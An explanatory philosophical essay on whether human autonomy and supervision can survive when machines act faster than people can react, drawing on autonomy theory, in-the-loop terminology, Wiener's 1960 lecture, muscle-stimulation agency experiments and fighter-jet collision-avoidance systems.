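# Whether autonomy can be preserved when systems decide and act faster than humans can supervise them

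## Why fast systems seem to set autonomy against ethics

Autonomy means self-government, but philosophers and lawyers use the word for people who live by their own values and decisions, while engineers use it for machines that carry out a task without a person directing every step. Both meanings are relevant to systems that have to act within a fraction of a second, such as automatic emergency brakes and weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, and to systems that make more decisions in an hour than anyone could read in a week. If nobody can check such a system in time, people must either let it act unchecked or act too late themselves, and neither seems acceptable.

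Most attempts to avoid choosing between autonomy and ethics redefine autonomy. Some writers locate it in the feeling of having done something oneself, others in earlier plans, consent, shared rules, or even the machine. Judging these proposals requires knowing what autonomy was supposed to be and why speed threatens it.

### One word, two meanings

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek *autós* (self) and *nómos* (law). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, writers once applied it to institutions, such as churches that claimed independence from the Pope, and it became prominent in philosophy only with Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century.

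People have personal autonomy when they govern their own lives by values and decisions they can call their own. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), sorts the conditions philosophers have proposed for autonomy into two groups. Competence conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires that move people be their own rather than the work of a manipulator. Christman also distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whose desires lie behind an act, from freedom, which concerns whether a person is able to act. A locked door can therefore take away someone's freedom without affecting their autonomy.

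Machine autonomy requires much less. It is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short 2020 guide by law researchers, adds three qualifications. A system is autonomous only in relation to someone, usually its operator. Its autonomy also varies by task: an autopilot may hold an aircraft's altitude while people still do the refuelling. Finally, autonomy is a matter of degree, which an observer can measure either by how often the pilot has to step in or by how general an instruction the aircraft can follow. An aircraft that needs only the order to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has more machine autonomy than one that needs coordinates and air speeds. The lawyer Simon Chesterman also distinguishes automated from autonomous systems in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019). He counts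 cruise control as automated because the driver remains in active control, while an autonomous vehicle takes decisions without the driver's input.

Philosophers and engineers both use the word "autonomy" because both senses involve the absence of outside direction. Vincent Müller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, points out that even the engineers' sense concerns a power relation, namely who is in control and who is responsible. But the Greek roots of the word mean "self" and "law", and the engineers' sense leaves out the law. A machine that acts without direction need not have given itself any law, since it pursues goals set by its designers and operators. Müller accordingly holds that responsibility implies autonomy in the philosophers' sense, but that a system can have considerable technical autonomy without raising the question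 of whether it is responsible.

Using the same word for machines and people can lead to a second mistake, which is to assume that any autonomy a machine gains is lost by a person. A washing machine that picks its own cycle doesn't reduce its owner's control over her own life. Whether a faster and more consequential machine does depends on what personal autonomy requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

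### Three accounts of personal autonomy

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself", and Kant developed this idea into a theory of morality. He defined autonomy as "the property the will has of being a law unto itself", in the translation that Natalie Stoljar quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. The law cannot come from a ruler, a priest or the person's passing desires, which vary with circumstance. Kant's test is therefore formal, and requires a person to act only on principles that they could consistently will as laws for everyone. Anyone who can impose such a law on themselves is bound by it, and is owed respect by others who can do the same. This moral autonomy is narrower than personal autonomy, which extends to careers, friendships and everything else in a life. Kant's account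 matters for fast systems because it ties autonomy to the principle behind an act rather than to how long anyone deliberated just before acting.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin replaced the universal law with endorsement, a person's reflective acceptance of a desire, decision or influence as their own. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you. His unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes that some other desire had won, so his will is not the will he wants to have, according to a Pomona College summary of the 1971 theory. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions, so his will has nothing to conform to. Dworkin cared more about the process than the fit between the two levels. By 1988 he no longer required people to identify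 with their motives, only to have "some ability both to alter one's preferences and to make them effective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). He also treated autonomy as a feature of a person's life over time, and freedom as a feature of particular acts. If Dworkin is right, one unexamined action does not make anyone less autonomous, though a life full of them might. The standard objection to both men is that their theories lead to a regress. If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it, something must also make the endorsement mine, since a manipulator could have planted that too.

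Relational accounts begin from this weakness. Stoljar discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, moves where his job takes him, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She appears to endorse all of it wholeheartedly. On Frankfurt's account she seems to be autonomous, and many feminist philosophers take that as a reason to doubt the account. Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar, quoted in Baumann (2008), say relational theories share the conviction that people are "socially embedded" and form their identities within relationships. The theories disagree about how relationships bear on autonomy. On causal versions, parents, teachers and friends help a person to become autonomous, and oppression can hinder that development. On constitutive versions, the social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for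 example, requires that people have actual power over the choices that direct their lives, so a contented slave is not autonomous whatever he endorses. If her condition is applied to a machine, it matters who can alter the machine or switch it off, and the user's approval would not be enough.

### The argument and its premises

A person supervises a system when they watch what it does and have the knowledge, time and power to stop or change it, so being present is not enough. The problem with fast systems can be stated as an argument with two versions, one about machine autonomy and one about personal autonomy.

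The machine-autonomy version runs:

1. The task has to be done faster than a person can supervise it (the speed premise).
2. So either the system decides alone or the action comes too late.
3. A morally serious decision is wrong unless a responsible person examines it before it takes effect (the supervision premise).
4. Where the stakes are serious, acting too late is wrong as well.
5. So the people in charge do wrong whichever course they choose.

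The personal-autonomy version runs:

1. People are autonomous only if they govern what others, machines included, do in their name.
2. A person governs an action only by examining it before it takes effect.
3. The task has to be done faster than a person can supervise it (the speed premise again).
4. So a person who lets a system act in time does not govern what it does in their name.

An answer to one version of the problem may not resolve the other. If a panel of responsible doctors examined every decision a machine made about a patient's treatment, the supervision premise would be satisfied, but the patient might still have had no say. Conversely, a woman who thinks hard about the risk before letting a program manage her savings has some claim to govern her own affairs, but her consent does nothing for strangers if the program's trades harm them.

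The supervision premise has its strongest support where machines might kill. Chesterman reports the common view that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and be accountable for that decision afterwards. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the General Assembly in 2018 that handing such decisions to machines would be "morally repugnant". The premise rests on a link between control and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* begins from the thought that most people want autonomy because they want to be accountable, and that a person who is not "calling the shots" apparently cannot be. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has warned of a "responsibility gap", in which neither the human nor the machine is responsible for a killing.

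Müller is less alarmed. He notes that people do not assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how a technology distributes risk, including who bears it, who benefits, and who decides. This is a good reply for brakes that occasionally fail, but it is less convincing for a weapon that selects a target, because the victim's family wants to know who made that choice, and a fair distribution of risk does not tell them. The premise is also ambiguous. "Decision" could mean the particular act (brake now, fire now) or the earlier choice to build and switch on a machine that acts in such cases, and people have time to examine that earlier choice.

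The premise that a system "has to" act fast is ambiguous. Physics may set the pace, as when a car approaches a wall, or the system may need to be fast only because a rival is. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told US senators in 2020 that the military should move its people to a more distant supervisory role so that it could decide at "the speed of relevance". That phrase could refer to either kind of necessity. An opponent's missile imposes a real deadline, but a general appeal to speed does not establish that there is one. Anyone who relies on the premise should explain what happens if the system waits.

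### Too little time, or too many decisions

Supervision can fail because the response window is too short. The response window is the time between the moment action becomes needed and the moment it is too late. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 kilometres an hour, and a driver with a reaction time of 0.27 seconds, a reasonable figure for a prepared person who makes one known response to one expected signal. Before the driver does anything, the car covers

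30 × 0.27 = 8.1 metres.

If an obstacle appears 8 metres ahead, the car hits it before the driver can begin to respond. The delay still matters at longer distances. Suppose the brakes reduce the speed by 8 metres per second every second. A car that begins to brake at once from 30 metres per second stops in 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres. The driver's car travels 8 metres before it begins to brake, so it passes the same point at about 11 metres per second, or roughly 41 kilometres an hour, which is fast enough to kill a pedestrian. And 0.27 seconds is only enough time to react. Examining a decision takes longer, because a person has to see what is happening, consider what else might be done and form a judgement. So a person may have enough time to react to a system but too little to supervise it.

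A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a person's presence does not guarantee supervision. An Uber test car travelling at 40 miles per hour struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to Chesterman, the car's software detected the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, a time in which the car would cover about 23 metres, but that braking function had been turned off to avoid erratic behaviour. A safety driver sat at the wheel, but the designers had not given the system any means of alerting her, and the police concluded that she had most likely been watching a video. She reached for the wheel just before the impact and braked after it. The 1.3 seconds was almost five times the reaction time in the calculation above, but she did not supervise the car because she did not know that it needed to be stopped. The arrangement failed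 on both sides of the dilemma, since nobody examined what the car was doing and the action still came too late.

Supervision can also fail when no single decision is urgent. Review capacity is the number of decisions a person can properly examine in a given time. A clerk who needs two minutes to examine a benefits claim can examine 210 in a seven-hour day. If a system decides 10,000 claims a day, she can examine only about 2 per cent of them, even if any one of them could have waited until the next morning. She could approve all 10,000 by spending two and a half seconds on each, and every one would be recorded as a human decision.

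A shortage of reviewers and a response window that is too short need different remedies. An organisation that is short of reviewers can hire more, examine a sample, or reduce the flow of cases. Forty-eight clerks, for example, would clear the 10,000 claims. If the organisation declines to pay for any of these remedies, the speed premise is true only because of its budget. Adding people does not help when the response window is too short, since even forty-eight drivers would not recover one of the 8 metres. In that case, a person can contribute only before or after the emergency.

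### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human's position with the word "loop", meaning a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The expression is old. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third position came later:

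- With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's command before it acts.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input or interaction.

These definitions generalize the ones Human Rights Watch gave for weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The US military's directive uses different terms. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" corresponds to a weapon with a human on the loop, and its broader "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human either on or out of the loop.

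The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's formal role, but don't show whether that person can catch errors. A person on the loop can override a system only if there is time to notice an error and act on it. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counted as "fully autonomous" any weapon supervised so little that it is in effect out of the loop. The clerk who approves a claim every two and a half seconds is formally in the loop, but may be no better able to catch an error.

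DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Defense Department should stop using the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop," partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Similarly, some would say a pilot who gives an uncrewed aircraft its initial order is on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, considers a human who gives only that order to be out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum quality for the human's involvement and draw attention away from the people who made earlier choices.

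His preferred standard is meaningful human control. In the version philosophers have developed, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and a person who understands the system must be able to answer for what it does ("tracing"). Neither condition is defined in terms of a loop. Meanwhile, the officials who rely on the older vocabulary have begun to doubt that a human can always be in the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said of always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible ..."

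### Wiener's version of the problem

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener anticipated this problem. He had named and largely founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and therefore stays open to human interference at any time. His counterexample was a draughts-playing program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

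His argument about speed applies even to machines that are not clever. He reasoned that even if people can eventually understand any machine, they may do so long after it has finished its task, when criticism can no longer prevent harm. Their understanding therefore has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise, because people are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

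Wiener then added that a person needs information as well as a working brake, which the sum leaves out. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. In another of his examples, a factory makes as many bottles as it can, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. The owner had plenty of time but lacked knowledge, which could happen at any speed. A definition of supervision therefore has to include knowledge alongside time and power.

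In the lecture's best-known moral remark, Wiener argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. The master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, who must often have dominated his master's actions. He thought people would want the same impossible combination from machines.

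It is doubtful that skill and obedience always conflict, and a guess about Roman households does not prove that they do. A pocket calculator is excellent at its work and perfectly obedient. The conflict appears when the work requires judgement, because the helper has to interpret an order or recognise that it no longer suits the situation. Short response windows call for this kind of help. If the machine cannot consult a person, it has to settle whatever the instructions left open, and the more it can settle well, the less it is simply doing as it was told.

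Wiener advised people to settle a machine's purpose before using it. If the machine acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He knew this would be hard. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game departed from what the country wanted, the machine might win the game at the expense of the country itself. Wiener's advice tells people when to exercise control, but he did not explain how they could be sure they had chosen the right purpose.

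### Ways out

Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny one of the argument's premises, or can accept that nobody examines the act in time and look for autonomy elsewhere. There are five main possibilities.

- Deny the speed premise. Perhaps the task can wait, or only a small part of it is urgent. This is promising where rivals or budgets set the pace and hopeless where a car is 8 metres from a wall.
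- Deny the supervision premise, or its counterpart about self-government. Perhaps someone can answer for a decision they never examined, and perhaps an action counts as a person's own if they endorse it afterwards, or if they have a sense of agency, the feeling that they caused it themselves.
- Move autonomy to another time. Prior authorisation is a decision taken in advance that permits a system to act later, within stated limits, without asking again. It gives a person time to think, at the price of thinking before the facts are in.
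- Move autonomy to a group. Designers, operators and regulators might together govern a system that none of them could supervise alone, provided that responsibility does not become so widely shared that nobody has any.
- Move autonomy into the machine, as John Hooker does with his proposal for an ethical machine that acts on reasons it could defend. Speed would then be harmless to ethics, but the people on whose behalf the machine acts might still not be governing their own lives.

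## Muscle stimulators that move a person before the person reacts

One reply to the argument is that an action stays a person's own as long as it feels like their own. A machine could then act at any speed, provided its timing preserved that feeling. Engineers have tested something close to this idea on a small scale, with muscle stimulators that bend a person's finger before the person reacts.

Electrical muscle stimulation sends a current through electrodes on the skin to make the muscle underneath contract. It began as a medical treatment to restore movement after spinal cord injuries. In a healthy person it can save time, because it skips most of the steps in a reaction. Someone who taps a screen when a target appears has to see the target, choose a response and send a command down the arm, which takes about 0.25 seconds. A current applied to the forearm produces the tap in roughly 0.04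 seconds, so a device that starts soon enough can complete the tap before the person would have done so unaided.

### Timing the current to keep the feeling

When a muscle stimulator moves people before they react, they usually report that they did not make the movement themselves. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked whether better timing could preserve people's sense of agency. They drew on research suggesting that people take around 200 milliseconds to become aware of an intention. If the current arrived within that time, a person who was already about to make the same movement might find it hard to tell whether the current or their own intention had caused it.

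Twelve participants each rested a hand above a touchscreen, with the ring finger free, and tapped as fast as they could when a target appeared. The experimenters placed electrodes over the muscle that bends that finger and adjusted the current until a single pulse produced a tap without pain. Vibration motors on the arm masked the tingling. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. After every tap, the participant rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Each person made 50 taps, 600 in all.

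Unaided, participants took 267 milliseconds on average to tap. When the pulse came within 10 milliseconds of the target, the tap came after about 48 milliseconds and the average rating was 1.25. When the pulse came at about 300 milliseconds, the average rating rose to 6.81, but the taps took 282 milliseconds, so the device saved no time. Between these extremes, ratings averaged 5.13 for taps that came up to 80 milliseconds early and 1.89 for taps about 160 milliseconds early.

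Kasahara and his colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the ratings. If *g* is the time gained in milliseconds and *A* is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve is

*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017(*g* − 77.6))).

*A* equals one half when *g* is 77.6, which they rounded to 80. To find when the device should fire, they took a typical reaction time of 280 milliseconds and subtracted the 80 they wanted to gain and the 40 the current needs to produce a tap:

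280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears.

This setting is a compromise, marking the point at which the curve has lost half its height, equivalent to a rating of 4 out of 7. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the touchscreen added about 60 milliseconds of delay. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a sensor that responded within a millisecond. It settled on a gain of 40 milliseconds, at which 15 of the 18 participants stayed above the halfway mark.

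The second experiment in the 2019 paper compared four arrangements, with 12 new participants and ten taps in each:

- The participant tapped, and the device fired at 160 milliseconds.
- The participant relaxed, and the device fired at 160 milliseconds.
- The participant tapped, and felt a current too weak to move the finger.
- The participant tapped, and the device fired as soon as the target appeared, as earlier devices had done.

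Firing at 160 milliseconds made people significantly faster than they were with the weak current. People also rated it significantly higher than firing immediately, which they rated no better than sitting still while the device made the tap. But they still rated it below unaided taps. The gain in speed may also have been modest. These participants averaged 229 milliseconds unaided, so a tap at about 200 milliseconds would have saved the average person closer to 30 milliseconds than 80.

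The comparison between tapping and relaxing matters most for autonomy. Kasahara and colleagues found that when the device fired at 160 milliseconds, reaction times did not differ significantly between people who tried to tap and people who relaxed. Intending to tap apparently had little effect on when the finger moved, but it greatly changed how the movement felt, since relaxed participants gave it an average rating of 1.1. One participant in the first experiment said he answered 7 when he did not notice the device moving him, although in many of those trials the current had been faster than he was.

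### What a rating can tell us

Kasahara and his colleagues interpreted their results using three conditions that the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed for feeling that one has caused something. The thought of acting has to come just before the act, the outcome has to fit the thought, and the thought has to be the only *apparent* cause. A well-timed pulse can satisfy all three even though the current is another cause, because the person does not notice it.

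Researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai and colleagues (2024) had 48 people watch a clock with a fast-moving hand and report when they had pressed a switch, or when they had heard a tone that followed 250 milliseconds later. When people pressed the switch themselves, they judged that the press came 36 milliseconds later than they did when there was no tone. When the stimulator made them press it, the shift was 13 milliseconds and not statistically significant.

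The two measures do not always agree, even though the shift in judged time looks like a way to detect authorship without asking anyone's opinion. In a second experiment, Nagai and colleagues tried six delays for the current and found a significant shift in the judged time of the press at only one of them. The ratings at that delay were not distinctly higher than those at the others. Participants who pressed the switch themselves while feeling a harmless tingle gave higher ratings but showed no significant shift. The judged time of the tone was not a clear sign of authorship either, because it shifted even when the tone followed a tingle that moved nobody.

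Neither measure, then, directly shows who or what produced a movement. The ratings can err in both directions. Some people gave the highest rating to taps that the current had produced, while in the 2019 experiment the weak current lowered the average rating for wholly voluntary taps to 6.4.

### When the person wants something else

The 2019 experiments could not show what happens when a device forces a different action from the one a person intends, because the experimenters had "purposely removed any possibility of choice". Everyone wanted to tap, and the device always made them do so. *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2022) added a choice by using the Stroop test, in which the word "blue" might appear in red letters and the participant has to respond to either the word or the colour. Fifteen people answered by tapping with the left or right hand, which took about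 516 milliseconds unaided. Electrodes on both arms could force either answer, right or wrong, at one of seven moments.

When the person and the device used the same hand, the ratings rose smoothly as the current came later, much as before. When they used different hands, the ratings split sharply, with people claiming the answer if they had touched the screen first and disowning it if the device had. So people are better at noticing a machine that overrules them, at least when it moves the wrong hand, than one that only anticipates them.

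Tajima and colleagues also found that when participants and the device gave the same answer, participants were more likely to claim it as their own if it was correct, even when the current came at the same moment. Part of this difference may come from how the experimenters sorted the trials. They counted a trial as agreement whenever only one side of the screen registered a touch, so a participant who gave up after seeing the device answer wrongly would have counted as agreeing with it. But if the effect is real, success makes people feel more strongly that an action was theirs without giving them any more control over it.

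A simpler test of disagreement is to ask people sometimes to do nothing. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, had 12 participants tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition the device fired on every trial, at a time adjusted to each person, following the 2019 method. In the other it waited for an electrical signal from the participant's own muscle, which appears shortly before the finger moves. The results were very different:

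| | Device fires at a fixed time | Device waits for the muscle signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average agency rating, green light | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Average agency rating, red light | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct trials | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Average reaction time, green light | 231.8 ms | 242.2 ms |

Half the lights were red, so 50.4 per cent is about what a person would score if their finger tapped at every light. Participants could rarely resist the current. One said, "I tried not to move", and another reported going "loose" because the device was going to fire anyway. Participants also rated the fixed-time device poorly on green lights, when it did what they wanted, probably because they had felt it move them against their will on red ones.

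### The price of waiting for a decision

The device in *Myo Action* speeds up a movement that the person has already begun. It detects the electrical activity that appears in a muscle some tens of milliseconds before the muscle moves anything, and turns on a current about 0.3 milliseconds after detecting it. The nervous system normally recruits small, slow fibres before large, fast ones, which gives fine control. The outside current recruits both at once, so the muscle builds up force faster than it would have by itself.

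In a task with no red lights, this cut the average reaction time from 198.6 to 175.3 milliseconds. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 30 metres per second, covers about 70 centimetres in the 23 milliseconds saved. Most of the reaction time remains because the person still has to see the light and decide. A device triggered by the person's decision can shorten only the time after that decision, so it cannot help when the response window closes before the person decides.

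The same laboratory has also tried to speed people up without forcing a movement. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) used a magnetic coil held against the head to make the part of the brain that controls movement more excitable. The pulse was about 81 per cent of the strength needed to produce a muscle response, so the person still had to make the movement. Twelve participants rated their agency well above what they reported with muscle stimulation, and not significantly below what they reported when the coil was over an unrelated part of the brain. But the main statistical test found no significant effect on speed, and a gain of about 8 milliseconds appeared only in a further analysis that accounted for variation between trials. The experiment also didn't include any decisions, so the expectation that primed people could still choose freely remains untested.

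### Feeling like the author and being the author

These experiments count against the proposal that autonomy survives wherever the feeling of acting survives. A designer can strengthen that feeling without giving the person more control over the movement. Kasahara and colleagues give the example of an earlier device that helps a person catch a falling pen. Their model predicts that applying the current 150 milliseconds after the pen drops, instead of 10, would raise the person's rating of the feeling from 0.18 to 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the person would still catch the pen. But the later current would still close the person's hand if they had decided to let the pen fall.

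A better test is whether the process that produced the movement would have stopped had the person decided otherwise. The fixed-time stimulator fails this test on both red and green lights, because the same pulse would have come whatever the person had decided. Someone who wanted to tap may fully endorse the movement without having controlled it. The device that waits for a muscle signal mostly passes, though its errors show that it sometimes fired when the person meant to keep still.

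Harry Frankfurt proposed a similar idea in 1978. In his theory, a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens, whatever caused it. As Carter explains the theory, a pupil that widens in fading light moves purposefully, but the person does not guide it, so it is not her action. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance. "What counts is that he was prepared to intervene if necessary", Frankfurt wrote, and that he was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

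Frankfurt's own 1969 thought experiment is a difficult case for any test of this kind. Black wants Jones to do something, and is ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible, although nothing he could have decided would have changed the outcome.

Suppose Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Di Nucci replies that if Black had taken over, the killing would not have been Jones's action, because Jones would not have been guiding it. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, even if Smith would have died anyway. A critic can make the case harder by reducing Black's interference to a brief nudge at the moment of decision, after which Jones does the rest. This dispute does not affect the stimulator case, because the current bends the finger on every trial, whereas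 Black remains idle and Jones kills Smith by his own decision.

The feeling of control still matters as evidence that a person is the author of an action, although it cannot substitute for authorship. In the 2021 experiments, people whose finger moved the instant the light came on said they lost the motivation to try. A person who has stopped trying is unlikely to notice when something goes wrong, so a device that destroys the feeling of control may also weaken the control that person still has.

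### What skilled people do without thinking

If guidance is what matters, an action can be a person's own even if nobody examined it first. Skilled people act this way all the time. A pianist does not consider each note, and a fluent speaker seldom chooses each word. Small, in *basic action and practical knowledge*, describes a widely accepted picture in which practical reasoning stops at a certain point and skill takes over. The philosopher Peter Railton calls acting well in this unreflective way "fluent agency".

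There is also a logical reason why some actions must count as a person's own without being examined first. Examining a decision is itself an action, so if every action had to be examined before it could count as the person's own, each examination would need an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. The premise that a person governs an action only by examining it before it takes effect is therefore false as it stands.

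The supervision premise also looks too strong. A driver who brakes for a child before having time to think has made a morally serious choice without examining it, and nobody thinks she did wrong. If she had been drunk, people would blame her for drinking before she drove. Here people judge how she prepared and whether she was fit to drive.

Skill also changes what it makes sense to ask a person to control. A pianist playing a fast run probably cannot cancel a single note once her hand has begun to play it. She can still slow down, play more softly or stop, and she will notice if the run goes wrong. She guides the passage as a whole, which lasts long enough for her to correct it. Speed alone therefore does not defeat autonomy if the fast movements are part of a longer activity that the person can steer.

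The obvious objection is that the pianist trained her skill and owns it, while someone else has set the stimulator. She learned from her own mistakes and adapts when she turns to a harder piece, but a stimulator with fixed timing does neither. Tanaka and colleagues point out that when researchers made the task slightly harder without changing the timing, people's sense of agency fell further.

However, training cannot be the whole difference. Nobody chose their first language or the way they learned to walk, yet both are as much their own as any skill they set out to acquire. A device can also help to train a skill. In their main experiment, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues measured how fast 17 people reacted without a stimulator, before and after practising with one. When the stimulator had been timed to preserve some sense of agency, they were about 8 milliseconds faster afterwards, and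 for as long as that gain lasted, it did not depend on the device.

The paper attributes the improvement to the sense of agency, but this is less certain. Practice with a current that came at once produced an average gain of about 4 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from either zero or the 8-millisecond gain. Only the comparison with a current that came too late to help showed a clear advantage. The measurements came straight after practice, so they show a short-term adaptation rather than a lasting skill.

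The objection still holds when something goes wrong. A pianist who keeps hitting a wrong note can practise until she stops. If a stimulator keeps firing at the wrong moment, its user can switch it off but will probably need an engineer to correct it.

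## Aircraft and cars that take over in the last seconds

A muscle stimulator with fixed timing bends the finger regardless of what its user has decided. Other machines take over only when a person is about to fail at something they clearly want, such as staying alive. Such a takeover might respect personal autonomy because it carries out what the person was already trying to do. John Hooker similarly holds that a rescue consistent with someone's plan does not violate their autonomy. On this view, how the movement feels doesn't matter, but the takeover has to match what the person wants. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft is probably the best evidence that this is possible.

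### Waiting until the last moment

Distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Most of the older protective systems sounded a warning but relied on the pilot to steer away, and the pilot might be unable to hear it. Whitcomb and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that reducing accidents much further would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

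Auto GCAS runs in the background throughout a flight:

1. It works out where the aircraft is, how fast it is moving and which way it is pointing.
2. It looks up the height of the ground ahead in a digital map.
3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now, by rolling until its wings were level and pulling up at 5g, which presses pilots into their seats with five times their normal weight.
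4. As long as that escape path clears the ground, it leaves the controls alone.
5. When the escape path is about to touch the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
6. Once the aircraft is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, describes the data and the manoeuvre. *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a patent by Hook, Prosser and Skoog (2017) for a related system, includes the same step of simulating an escape before deciding whether one is needed. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system on the newer F-35A also prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond.

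A cockpit recording shows how late the system acts. On 5 May 2016 a student pilot was practising combat manoeuvres with the Arizona Air National Guard. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that he lost consciousness in a turn that reached 8.4g. His F-16, then at about 17,000 feet, went into a steepening dive. According to Aviation Week, which obtained the footage, the aircraft passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots as his instructor radioed him to recover. Two seconds later it was at 10,800 feet and 652 knots, pointing 55 degrees below the horizon, and the instructor called again. At 8,760 feet the instructor called a third time, just as the system began the recovery. The student regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick himself.

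At that speed and angle, the aircraft was losing about 900 feet a second, so it was less than ten seconds from sea level and closer still to the ground beneath it. Pulling out of a dive also uses up height. If the speed stays constant, the height lost is

*h* = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) ÷ (*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *n* is the strength of the pull in g and *γ* is the angle of the dive. For 652 knots (335 metres per second), a 5g pull and a 55-degree dive, *h* comes to about 1,160 metres, or 3,800 feet, before counting the time needed to roll upright. At half the speed, the same pull-out would need only a quarter of the height. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be a poor trigger, since it would come too late for a fast dive or interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

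### Why avoiding the crash comes third

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks preventing a collision third among the system's design rules. The first rule is "Do No Harm". If the system cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on a false reading might fly the aircraft into the ground. The second is "Do Not Interfere", which requires the system to stay out of the way unless a collision is imminent and puts the pilot's mission ahead of maximum safety. Under these rules, some aircraft will crash that a system designed to intervene more readily would have saved.

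There are practical reasons for accepting this. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly close to the ground as part of their work, and Fighter Sweep, an aviation site, says the system does not interfere with normal strafing and low-level flying. An unwanted 5g pull could ruin an attack or throw the aircraft towards another one. It might also lead the pilot to turn the system off and lose its protection.

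Waiting also makes it easier to infer what the pilot wants. A pilot in a steep dive at 10,000 feet may be attacking something. If he has done nothing by the last chance to pull up, his exact aim no longer matters, because almost any plan other than suicide then requires pulling up. Late intervention therefore protects autonomy by leaving the pilot in charge for longer and by reducing the chance of mistaking his purpose.

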